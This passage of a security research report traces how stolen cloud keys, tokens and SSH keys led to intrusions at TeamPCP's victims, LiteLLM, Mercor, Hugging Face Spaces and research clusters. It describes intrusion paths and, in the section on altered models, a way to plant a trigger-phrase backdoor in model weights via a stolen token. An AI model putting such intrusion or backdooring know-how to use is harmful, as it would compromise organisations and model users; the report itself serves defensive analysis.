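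The result is only indirect evidence about cloud accounts and model repositories, whose protections differ from a company network's. It does suggest that the cost of skilled labour will protect victims less than it used to. In Codatus' test, only five of 139 uses went beyond checking that a key worked. If exploring an account becomes cheap enough to automate, more thieves may do it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

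## Cases in which stolen secrets led to cloud accounts and storage

Planted keys show what thieves do in accounts that hold nothing valuable, but the best evidence about real accounts comes from companies that investigate break-ins, because they can read the victims' cloud logs. In March 2026, the security company Wiz investigated break-ins at several of its customers by TeamPCP, the criminal group behind that month's litellm attack.

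### TeamPCP's use of stolen cloud keys

Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* covers four tools that the group hijacked: the security scanners Trivy (19 March) and KICS (23 March), litellm (24 March), and a library from the communications company Telnyx (27 March). In all four, the malware collected cloud keys, SSH keys and build-system secrets.

The attackers first checked which secrets still worked. They used TruffleHog, the tool whose use exposed the intruder at Grafana, to send test requests to AWS, Azure and other online services. Wiz saw the first checks on 19 March, hours after the Trivy malware appeared. Checking takes very little effort and narrows a large set of secrets to the few worth a person's attention.

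In a stage that security researchers call discovery, the attackers requested lists of each account's users, roles, machines, databases and buckets to find out what the working AWS keys could access. Wiz reports that discovery began as soon as 24 hours after the theft. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Moves From OSS to AWS Environments* treats 24 hours as the group's normal pace, but Wiz gives that only as the fastest time. The attackers were particularly interested in containers and AWS's secrets manager.

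The attackers then ran their own code in victims' containers. AWS lets an authorised user open a session inside a running container, normally to debug it, and a thief whose stolen key has the right permissions can do the same without exploiting any flaw. Code running there can use the container's role, which may have access to storage that the key doesn't.

In the last stage Wiz reports in AWS, the attackers copied data in bulk from buckets, databases and the secrets manager. Wiz doesn't name or count the victims, or describe what was in the buckets. Copied files often contain more secrets, which attackers could use to repeat the sequence in another account.

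TeamPCP made little effort to hide. It used tools that security software easily recognises, and it used names such as "massive-exfil" for things it created. A quieter group might have carried out the same intrusion unnoticed.

Most of the AWS activity Wiz describes probably began with Trivy, not litellm. Wiz lists three network addresses from which the attackers explored AWS accounts. Two were last active on 23 March, the day before the malicious litellm releases. The third was active from 19 to 25 March and is the only one Wiz links to running code and copying data in AWS. Some of the attackers' later targets from this third address could have been litellm users.

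This speed suggests that the thieves used the secrets themselves, though Wiz can't rule out that other groups had copies. Secrets certainly changed hands later. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes a company that the extortion gang Lapsus$ threatened, and traces the first break-in there to a key that TeamPCP had stolen. It also reports that groups Wiz believes are separate from TeamPCP used GitHub tokens weeks after the tokens were stolen in May. Vect, a ransomware group, began publishing victims' data on 15 April, and Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP’s Supply Chain Attacks* attributes that data to secrets stolen by TeamPCP.

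Nobody has published how many companies suffered an intrusion of this kind. eSecurity Planet's figure of more than 2,500 organisations refers to exposed secrets, and Wiz later reported only that the campaign moved through hundreds of organisations.

In some cases, the malware used a stolen cloud secret before the attackers had seen it. Trend Micro analysed the version that TeamPCP put in April into elementary-data, a Python package for monitoring data. If the code found AWS credentials on the infected machine, it listed the secrets those credentials could reach in AWS Secrets Manager and copied their contents. A company that revoked the AWS key ten minutes later would still have had to replace every secret the code had copied.

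In response to Wiz's findings, an AWS spokesperson told SecurityWeek that customers should use temporary credentials instead of long-term keys. Attackers can still use stolen temporary credentials before they expire. In one case, Wiz saw temporary credentials from a Linux machine's role in use on a Windows computer, presumably the attacker's.

### LLMjacking

The person who hijacked litellm in October seems to have wanted something different. Martin, citing Wiz's findings, reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. There is no public evidence that the attacker did anything further with those credentials, such as running the models or opening a storage bucket.

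Wang puts the upload at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October and the end of downloads from PyPI at 13:23, so the tests had begun by about 16:10. A company that learned of the attack when PyPI blocked the package had less than three hours to find its infected machines and revoke their keys before the tests began.

Wiz compared the requests to LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on someone else's cloud account. Cloud providers charge the account's owner by the amount of text the models process, so a thief can use the models for free or sell access for less than the normal price. The security company Sysdig first described the practice in May 2024.

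A thief who wants to run models on the victim's account needs permission to run them and usually cares little about what else the account contains. The thief also has reason to stay unnoticed, since the access lasts until the owner sees the bill or revokes the key. Someone planning extortion needs private data instead, and will eventually contact the victim.

The October attacker seems to have wanted the same thing from LiteLLM as from its users. Wang writes that the attacker broke into several of the company's internal systems and looked mainly for keys to AI models. Still, checking for models takes seconds, and someone could do it first and copy data afterwards. The October attacker's identity is unknown. Australian police have charged two men accused of belonging to TeamPCP, but that group is linked to the March attack, not the October one.

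A break-in at Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly available models for other businesses, suggests that LLMjackers sometimes take data. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) summarises Uber's notices to American state authorities. Hackers stole internal credentials from Fireworks, used them to get into Uber's account there, and took drivers' personal information. The notices cover at least 7,870 people in three states. Notion, which makes note-taking software, said the breach also exposed some of its customers' data, including transcripts of AI chats. Fireworks said the evidence pointed to an LLMjacking group. It isn't clear how the hackers got the credentials or how long they waited to use them.

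Other thieves collect keys to AI models along with any other secrets they find. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* (2026) describes a tool that removes TeamPCP's malware from infected machines and steals the machines' secrets for its own operator. The tool doesn't mine cryptocurrency, and SentinelLABS expects the operator to make money from fraud, spam, extortion or resale.

### An exposed key and an administrator account in eight minutes

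On 28 November 2025, Sysdig watched an attacker do nearly all of these things in one AWS account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) traces the break-in to AWS keys that the victim had left in public storage buckets. Because malware did not steal the keys, the case is evidence of how far an attacker can get with a key, but not of how often malware obtains one.

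The buckets held documents for an AI model to look up when answering questions. The buckets' names were typical of common AI tools, and the attacker was searching for such names. One of the keys belonged to a user who could read most of the account, change some small programs that ran there, and make limited use of AI models.

The attacker first tried and failed to take on roles whose names suggested administrator rights. The attacker then replaced the code of one of the small programs, which ran with an administrator's role, so the new code could create a key for an administrator. This took three attempts, the first of which targeted a user called "adminGH" who turned out not to be an administrator. The attacker went from getting the exposed key to having an administrator's key in eight minutes.

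In the access graph, permission to change that program was in effect a "can act as" arrow to its role.

Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack, but 14 of these are separate sessions under only six roles. The other five are users, so there were 11 different identities. Four of the users already existed, and the attacker created the fifth with full administrator rights. Revoking the original key at that point would have achieved little, because the attacker could have continued as any of the other identities.

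With administrator access, the attacker collected secrets, logs, program code and internal data from the buckets. Brucato and Clark don't describe the internal data. The attacker checked that the account wasn't recording prompts to AI models, then ran nine models, including several versions of Claude.

The attacker then tried five times to start one of AWS's largest GPU machines, but AWS had none available. A smaller one, priced at $32.77 an hour, did start. The attacker shut it down after five minutes, so it cost the victim less than $3. Running it for a month would have cost about $23,600. Brucato and Clark couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to train a model or resell the computing power.

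They think a language model helped throughout. The attacker's code was unusually tidy for something written so fast, and one script tried to fetch its training software from a repository that didn't exist. The attacker also tried to enter AWS accounts with IDs such as 123456789012. None of this proves that a model was making the decisions, but an eight-minute break-in is consistent with the worry that AI will make it easier to explore a stolen account.

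### Tracing a break-in to the first theft

In the clearest case of malware leading to a cloud administrator's account, the first secret stolen was a GitHub token. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response division. The unnamed victim used Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. On 24 August 2025, attackers put a credential stealer into Nx.

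An employee opened a code editor, and its Nx add-on updated itself and ran the malware. The malware used an AI tool already on the computer to help find files worth stealing. The malware also took the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public GitHub repository. Someone used the token the same day.

Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 was exploring the company's GitHub account. Using a tool that extracts secrets from build systems, it got the credentials of an account the company used for automated work. On the third day it used that account to obtain temporary AWS credentials.

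The company's build jobs used temporary AWS credentials instead of a stored key. AWS issued these credentials for a particular role once GitHub verified the job's identity. Hugging Face's trusted publishing works similarly, and has the same weakness if an attacker controls the build system. The company's AWS role was allowed to create other roles, so the attackers created one with full administrator rights. They went from one stolen token to control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours.

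UNC6426 then copied files from the company's buckets, deleted its production machines and databases, and made all its private code repositories public. The company noticed three days after the infection and quickly shut the attackers out. Google doesn't describe the copied files.

Mandiant could follow each step from the infected computer to the buckets, which makes this much stronger evidence than a breach that happened soon after a malware attack. The only uncertainty is whether the two sets of attackers are connected. Google attributes the malware to an unknown group and the cloud intrusion to UNC6426. The token was in a public repository, so UNC6426 may have found it there.

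The link is weaker at Mercor, which recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that by 2 April, nine days after the malicious litellm releases, Mercor had confirmed a breach and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the litellm attack. If the breach began with that attack, it happened within those nine days.

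Mercor still blamed litellm after finishing its investigation. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated 25 June, links the breach to malware in what it calls LiteLLM's "widely used code scanning tool". That describes Trivy rather than litellm, which doesn't scan code. The wording is probably a slip, but it leaves some doubt about which hijacked tool Mercor meant.

Mercor doesn't appear to have said which secret the malware took or how the thieves used it to reach its data. Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* reports that the gang claimed to have entered through Mercor's Tailscale VPN, which connects staff to internal systems. The gang could have got into the VPN with a secret stolen through litellm or by phishing, which Nolan notes Lapsus$ has often relied on. Wiz traced the breach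 of another Lapsus$ victim to a key stolen by TeamPCP, which makes the litellm explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes from storage buckets that held video interviews and passports. Nolan reports that the samples Lapsus$ published appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed the four-terabyte claim when TechRepublic published *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

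Mercor's own conclusion was much narrower. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that only "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The security companies Mandiant and Latacora took part in the investigation, but the public conclusion comes from Mercor, which has an interest in reassuring its customers.

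### Infostealers at CircleCI and Snowflake's customers

Thieves were using ordinary infostealers to reach company data well before the attacks on litellm. CircleCI, whose build system tests and publishes other companies' software, described one case in its incident report of January 2023. Malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and copied a browser cookie, which let the thief act as the engineer despite two-factor login.

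The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's production systems, so the thief could create them too. CircleCI found signs that the thief explored its systems on 19 December and stole data on 22 December, six days after the infection. The thief took environment variables, tokens and keys that customers had stored with the company. CircleCI had encrypted this data, but the thief also took the encryption keys from a running program.

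One cookie had therefore given access to the secrets of many other companies. CircleCI told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored there. By the time of its report, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to their other systems as a result of the theft. A customer that used CircleCI to publish models could have stored a Hugging Face token or an AWS key there, but the report didn't identify any stolen models.

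The Snowflake thefts of 2024 affected more companies and took less skill. Snowflake sells cloud databases where companies gather data for analysis. A criminal group logged in to customers' databases with passwords that infostealer malware had copied, in some cases from contractors' personal computers. The affected accounts didn't require a second proof of identity, so the password was enough.

Mandiant, which investigated the thefts from Snowflake customer accounts, reported in June 2024 that about 165 organisations might have been exposed. It found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had passwords that had leaked earlier, some through malware infections as far back as November 2020. The thieves started using the passwords in April 2024, more than three years after the earliest infections. They reached entire databases of customer records. For example, they stole AT&T's records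 of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers.

Both cases are good evidence that an infostealer on one computer can expose a company's central data. Neither involved the theft of a training bucket, as far as the public accounts show.

### Training data and model weights

For each case, the table shows the furthest stage of the intrusion that anyone has reported. The entries come from victims, investigators and news reports, so they are not equally reliable.

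| Case | First secret | Time taken | Furthest point reported | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamPCP, March 2026 | Secrets from hijacked tools | Hours to the first checks; about a day to discovery at the fastest | Data copied from buckets, databases and secret stores | Wiz |
| litellm, October 2026 | AWS credentials | About 4.5 hours | Checks for available AI models | Martin, citing Wiz |
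| Sysdig's case, 2025 | AWS key in a public bucket | 8 minutes to administrator | Bucket data collected; AI models and a GPU machine used | Brucato and Clark |
| Nx, 2025 | GitHub token | Under 72 hours to administrator | Bucket files copied; production systems destroyed | Google |
| Mercor, 2026 | Not public | Nine days at most, if litellm was the start | Experts' personal data and some customer data | Mercor; teiss |
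| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Internal credentials | Not public | Customers' data | Bureau of AI |
| CircleCI, 2022 | Browser cookie | Six days | Customers' stored secrets | CircleCI |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Passwords | More than three years for the oldest | Customers' databases | Mandiant |

None of these reports shows that anyone used a stolen secret to copy private model weights from cloud storage. None confirms the theft of training data from a bucket either, although that may have happened at Mercor.

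Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the Mercor thieves obtained some customers' datasets and information about those customers' secret AI projects. TechRepublic, citing WIRED, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and that OpenAI was investigating whether its training data had been exposed. These precautions are sensible, but they don't establish that anyone took the data.

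Mercor later said that the breach had only a limited effect on customer data, because many customers work on their own platforms. This implies that some customer data was affected, and given Mercor's business, that data could easily include training data. Mercor told each customer what it had found about that customer's data (Mercor, 2026), but those findings don't seem to be public. Mercor also said that all the leading AI companies had increased their work with it in the preceding months, which is weak evidence that they didn't consider the loss a disaster.

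Halborn's *Explained* (2026) claims that the Mercor data revealed how Anthropic names its tools, and that this helped unauthorised people use the company's restricted Mythos model. Halborn is a security company writing about someone else's breach, so the claim needs better support. Even if it's true, using the model is different from having a copy of its weights.

The attacker in Sysdig's case came closest to looking for weights. The attacker listed the account's custom models and training jobs, and left behind a script that would have copied a model checkpoint from a bucket if the checkpoint existed. The script seems to have been meant to continue training the model on the victim's GPU machines, not to take it elsewhere. Brucato and Clark don't report that it ever found a checkpoint.

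The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that such thefts are rare. American states require companies to notify people whose personal information is stolen, which is why the public knows about the thefts of data on Uber's drivers and Mercor's experts. A company whose model is stolen usually has no similar duty and may prefer to stay quiet. Some victims may not know about the theft. Wiz points out that cloud providers don't record access to individual stored files unless the customer turns that on, so a company could learn that someone had entered its account without learning what they copied.

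Investigators also describe the stolen files in very general terms. The data that Wiz and Google say attackers copied from buckets could have included model weights or training sets, particularly as TeamPCP was copying in bulk. But most companies don't train their own models, and neither Wiz nor Google identifies any of these victims as an AI developer.

Wiz's later report includes one AI company. An extortion group that Wiz calls JINX-0163 broke into a cloud-hosted platform for developing AI, starting with a single Google Cloud service account. From there it collected thousands of secrets, some belonging to the platform's customers. Wiz doesn't explain how the group got into the first account. Customers of such a platform might well keep datasets and models in the accounts those secrets opened, but Wiz says only that the group threatens to publish stolen data unless its victims pay, and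 doesn't mention stolen models.

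## Cases in which stolen secrets led to code and model repositories

Some stolen secrets let a thief publish software in the victim's name. If that software is a popular library, the thief can run code on the machines of everyone who installs the next version, whereas copying a storage bucket mostly harms the company that owns it.

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, which the attacker has to persuade people to install. A hijacked library already has users, and many of them install new versions automatically. PyPI compared downloads during the March attack on litellm with the normal rate and estimated that 40–50% of installations were set to fetch the newest version.

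In the access graph, a publishing token connects to the machines of strangers who install the package. The token's owner can't map these connections in advance without knowing who will install it. Some of those machines store other publishing tokens, which the thief can use to hijack more packages. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it produces new secrets.

### From Trivy to litellm in March 2026

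The March chain began about three weeks before the malicious releases of Trivy, an open-source project of the security company Aqua Security. One of Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub handled outsiders' proposed changes unsafely. According to the internet company Akamai, an attacker exploited that job to steal a personal access token. TechNadu, summarising Aqua's timeline, describes the token as privileged and says it gave the attacker a foothold in the project's release process.

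Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced the project's secrets, but it didn't revoke them all at the same time. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a still-valid token could have copied the new secrets as Aqua created them. According to SecurityWeek, Trivy's maintainers confirmed to users that the attackers had used secrets from the first theft in the second attack. It is less certain whether the attackers used an old secret that Aqua was slow to revoke or a new one copied during the replacement.

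On 19 March TeamPCP took over Trivy's automation account. It released a malicious version of the scanner and pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub build jobs, to malicious code. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code, and someone with write access can move it. Projects that requested an older version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious code, but projects that identified the version by its cryptographic hash would not.

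The real scan still ran after the malicious code finished, so the build job looked normal. Unit 42 (2026) traces several further hijackings to secrets the attackers collected this way.

| Date in March | Secret | Software hijacked with it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Access to Trivy's automated account | Trivy and its two GitHub components |
| After 19 | npm publishing tokens | 47 JavaScript packages |
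| 21 | GitHub personal tokens | KICS |
| 24 | PyPI publishing token | litellm |
| 27 | PyPI publishing credentials | Telnyx's library |

Wiz dates the KICS attack to 23 March, two days later than Unit 42 does. Unit 42 reports that a script found and infected all 47 JavaScript packages in under a minute, which shows how little work each extra victim can take.

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three reasons why this exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. The build system fetched Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. All the steps of a build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the release step. Those secrets were long-lived and stored in environment variables.

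The attackers then uploaded their two versions directly to PyPI. They didn't need to change litellm's source code, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch. The same environment also held the secrets for publishing litellm's Docker images, but the company checked its recent images and found them clean. The attackers could probably have replaced the images too, and it isn't clear why they didn't.

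The link from Trivy to litellm is well supported. LiteLLM first suspected that someone had broken into a maintainer's PyPI account, then concluded within days that the token had leaked through Trivy, and PyPI reached the same conclusion. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that Rami McCarthy, an outside researcher, had also connected LiteLLM's build system to the Trivy attack. Dholakia and Jaff present the link as their understanding of events, not as proven.

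Aqua builds its commercial products on a separate platform, which never incorporated the malicious Trivy release. In an update from 1 April, Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reported that the company still had no indication that the attack had affected those products.

### The litellm chain of October 2026

The October attack started with a mistake by LiteLLM. On 27 May 2026 the company published a settings file in a public GitHub repository that contained the master key to its installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code changes and proposed them on GitHub. Wang recounts that the company quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

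Overwriting a file on GitHub doesn't reliably remove the old version, which can remain available at its original address. LiteLLM's own account of the attack links to the old version in this case.

The attacker first used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the company exposed it. That is much longer than in the tests, where thieves used planted AWS keys within minutes. The attacker may have found the key late or got it from someone else. The key was also for one company's own installation, so it would probably be harder for scanning software to recognise and test than an AWS key.

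Inside the platform, the attacker found the GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no scope limits, so it gave control of every company repository, which was more access than the agents needed. Two-factor login didn't help, because the owner had completed it before GitHub issued the token. Tokens of this kind also skip the repeat identity check that GitHub requires before certain sensitive changes.

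At 22:11 UTC the same day, the attacker started build jobs in two of the company's repositories to collect the secrets available there. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of both jobs minutes later. The jobs gave the attacker GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers and secrets for several other internal systems.

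The attacker now had three people's GitHub identities and tried to use them quietly. One could propose a change and another could approve it, so the change would look like ordinary work. The attacker wanted to make the repository that controls releases fetch its code from somewhere else. But only a few people could approve changes there, and the attacker couldn't get their approval.

The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the rules. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the attacker changed the source of the release from "BerriAI/litellm" to "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike repository with an extra hyphen in its name.

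The attacker still needed approval to publish a release. Normally, an engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office has to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release between them. The attacker used two of the stolen tokens to do both. The malicious version reached PyPI by 11:40 and the Docker registries six minutes later.

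| Secret | Step it made possible | Control at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Master key | Entry to the agent platform | Failed: LiteLLM noticed the leak but didn't revoke the key |
| Owner's GitHub token | Control of all repositories | Failed: the token had no limits and bypassed two-factor checks |
| Owner's GitHub token | Theft of secrets from build jobs | Failed: jobs on new branches could read the secrets |
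| Several GitHub tokens | Proposal to redirect the release | Held: the attacker couldn't get approval |
| Owner's GitHub token | Redirecting the release anyway | Failed: an owner could switch the rules off |
| Two GitHub tokens | Starting and approving the release | Failed: the company had relaxed the device rule |

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat multiple independent security controls. The controls look much less independent in the fuller account two days later, because the owner's token could override nearly all of them. Wang concedes that the attacker could have removed the device rule even if the company had never relaxed it. Wang thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to leave fewer suspicious log entries.

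Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route. Giving the agents a token that could only propose changes to one repository would probably have stopped the attacker soon after entry. Either measure would have been more useful than another approval step that an owner can turn off.

LiteLLM had also adopted PyPI's trusted publishing after the March attack, so in October there was no stored publishing token to steal, but the attacker controlled the build system that PyPI trusted.

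The attack did not affect customers who ran LiteLLM's private enterprise release, according to LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "security"*. A researcher at Upwind also helped limit the damage by reporting the attack at 12:06, less than half an hour after the upload. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The Docker images stayed available until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

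Most of this information comes from LiteLLM, which admits that some of its first statements were wrong. But its final version is unflattering to the company, and an outside report supports one important step. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, described the hostile build jobs of 10 October on the same day LiteLLM published its account.

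### Malware that publishes itself

In both litellm attacks, people seem to have chosen the target and prepared the release. A worm, which is malware that spreads by itself, can do this automatically. It copies the publishing tokens on an infected machine, looks up which packages those tokens can update, and publishes a new version of each with a copy of itself inside. Shai-Hulud 2, whose victims' machines GitGuardian studied, worked this way.

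A related campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud began on 11 May 2026 with TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries for building websites. The security company Aikido discovered the campaign, which affected more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, according to LiteLLM's summary. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) lists one TanStack package with over three million downloads a week, as well as software from OpenSearch, UiPath and the French AI company Mistral AI.

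In OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), Google's open-source security team attributes the campaign to TeamPCP and found that the malware stole credentials, then spread to every package it could access. One token can often update dozens of packages, so the number of hijacked packages is a poor guide to the number of stolen tokens.

One of the two hijacked PyPI packages was mistralai, Mistral AI's Python library, and the campaign also affected three of the company's npm packages. Programs use these libraries to send requests to the company's models. A stolen secret that lets an attacker update them doesn't necessarily give access to the models.

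The npm packages did little harm because their installation script referred to a file that didn't exist, so the malicious code couldn't run. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that the Python package, mistralai 2.4.6, did run its malicious code on Linux whenever a program imported the library. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models, but without this library, so the attack didn't expose its users.

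Mistral normally published the Python library through trusted publishing, but version 2.4.6 didn't come from its release system. The public repository had no matching code change, tag or build job. A likely explanation is that the malware found an ordinary upload token that still worked, since adopting trusted publishing doesn't cancel a project's older tokens. Similarly, in December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition library, with a PyPI token that the project had left active after moving to trusted publishing.

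The mistralai release would have been easier to spot than litellm's October release, which had a correct signed record of where it came from. Releases made through trusted publishing can carry such a record, but a version uploaded with a stolen token lacks one. Checking these records would protect a company against a stolen upload token but not against a thief who controls the build system.

The campaigns continued into the autumn. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported on 8 October that version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's JavaScript library contained credential-stealing malware. Tensorlake sells tools for building AI applications, so people who install its library probably have keys for paid AI models on the same machine. Based on the malware's family, the attackers most likely got in with a stolen publishing secret, but the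 family alone doesn't prove this.

### What Mistral AI ruled out

Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) attributes the malicious releases of Mistral's SDK packages to an automated worm and says that one developer's device was involved. The company removed the packages within about two to four hours of their upload and found no impact on its global infrastructure. It published the advisory on 12 May and closed its investigation within two days.

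GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), an advisory for the npm packages, says there was no indication that Mistral's infrastructure was compromised, which is slightly more cautious than saying it was not compromised.

If Mistral is right, the worm spread from one developer's device to libraries that other companies install, but didn't reach the systems that run Mistral's models. There is no sign that it targeted those systems. An intrusion that leaves a company's servers untouched can still lead to the loss of code, because a developer's computer can hold source code and tokens for private repositories.

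Mistral's short investigation may have been sufficient, since the company could list the secrets on the one known device and check their use fairly quickly. But it may also have missed something. Aqua thought it had dealt with its first theft too, and the attackers came back with the stolen secrets almost three weeks later.

### The secrets stored on Hugging Face Spaces

In the clearest public case involving a model hub, Hugging Face disclosed around 1 June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting small applications and the secrets developers store for them. The company suspected that someone had read some of these secrets. It revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens among them, emailed their owners, and advised users to replace their keys and tokens.

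Kenney and colleagues treat this as evidence only that Hugging Face detected access involving its store of secrets and considered those secrets potentially exposed. It doesn't establish that the intruder copied every secret or misused any of them. The company also didn't say publicly whether the intrusion had begun with a stolen secret, so it may not be the same kind of attack as the Trivy and litellm cases.

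A developer whose application uses a private model may keep a Hugging Face token in a secrets store like this one, and an intruder could have used it to copy or perhaps alter the model. Hugging Face could cancel its own tokens at once, but the owners of any AWS or OpenAI keys stored beside them had to cancel those themselves.

The secrets store remains a valuable target, judging by the number of stored secrets that Gu and colleagues later counted. Hugging Face announced better encryption for stored secrets as part of its 2024 response, but an application still has to receive its secrets in readable form when it runs.

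### Stolen or altered models

There doesn't seem to be a confirmed public case of someone using a stolen token to copy private weights from a model repository, or to alter a model that others then downloaded. Researchers have shown that both were possible. Lasso found working tokens that could change well-known models, and Wiz found one that could read about 1,000 private models. Lasso and Wiz both reported the tokens they found.

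The closest case dates from October 2022, when an intruder broke into the GitHub account and other repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing and making pictures. The intruder stole the company's source code and the weights of its private image models, which soon spread across the internet. NovelAI doesn't appear to have said whether the intruder used a stolen token.

Two better-known leaks happened without stolen secrets. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024 a model from Mistral appeared online, and the company blamed an employee of a customer with early access. All three leaks became public because someone posted the weights, a warning the owner would not get if a thief kept them or sold them privately.

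Theft of private model weights may be rare. Most of the thieves in the preceding cases wanted things they could use or sell quickly, such as keys to AI models, publishing rights and data for extortion. Private weights are harder to turn into money. Many private models are modified versions of free public ones and have little value to anyone except their owner, and the leading companies probably don't keep their best models on a public hub. The files are also large. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a thief with thousands of stolen tokens may not want to download many models of that size to find out which are valuable.

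Model theft may go unnoticed because a download with a stolen but valid token looks like a download by the owner. Companies may notice an unfamiliar network address, but researchers travel, and training jobs run on rented machines whose addresses change. Malware could also download the model from the infected machine, so the address would be familiar. The size of the transfer is little help in detecting theft either, since machines used for training regularly fetch hundreds of gigabytes. As with the theft of training data from cloud storage, a company that discovered the loss might have no duty to announce it.

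The lack of public cases is weak evidence about how often thieves copy private models. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves had copied private models on 20 occasions and that each theft independently had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

Altering a model leaves more evidence than copying one. The owner of a popular model could notice an update in the repository's history that nobody on the team had made, and anyone who had saved the old file could compare it with the new one. If each alteration had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that five would all stay secret would be only about 3%. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that thieves have not often altered popular models, but much weaker evidence that they have not copied private ones.

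The 50% might be too high for a careful attacker. The March release of litellm crashed a computer, and researchers could read the malicious code. An attacker who slightly changed a model's weights so that it misbehaved only in response to a certain phrase would cause no crash and leave no code to read. With a stolen token, the update would also appear to come from a real member of the team. People who load a model by name usually get the newest version, as litellm's users did, unless they specify an exact earlier one.

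Some thieves have probably copied private models without anyone announcing it, if only because software that collects tokens in bulk can also download any small repositories those tokens give access to. Secret changes to widely used models are probably much rarer, because attackers who want to run code on many machines can more easily do so by hijacking packages, which worked repeatedly in 2026.

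## Cases in which stolen secrets led to computing clusters

A model's weights usually exist on a cluster before anyone uploads them to a repository. The same cluster often holds the training data, the code and a large number of expensive processors, so an attacker who gets in has several things to steal.

### Why clusters are exposed

Users of a research cluster typically log in through the same few machines. An intruder with one researcher's SSH key therefore starts on a computer that hundreds of other people use. A single flaw in its software may let the intruder become root, the account that controls the whole machine and can read every user's key files.

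Administrators are often slow to fix such flaws, because updating a cluster means waiting for long jobs to finish. James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to an intrusion in 2020, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) that emptying the university's cluster for an update could take a week or more, so staff did it about once a year.

If the machines share users' home directories, an intruder can also add a new SSH key to the list of accepted keys in a user's directory. The intruder may then have access to every machine that shares the directory, even after the owner replaces the stolen key.

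Jobs also carry their owner's credentials, such as tracker keys, Kubernetes tokens and temporary cloud credentials. Hostile code inside one job can use all of these without access to the researcher's laptop.

Researchers tend to have accounts on several clusters. According to Davenport, British users start on a university machine and work up to regional and national ones, and the heaviest users and their students get accounts on as many as they can. Davenport points to two files that would help an intruder move between these machines: the list SSH keeps of machines a user has connected to, and a file many users keep with the username and key for each.

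A passphrase on the key would help, but the software lets users leave it blank. The administrator of a cluster has only the public half of the key, so they can't tell whether the owner protected the private half with a passphrase.

### European supercomputers in 2020

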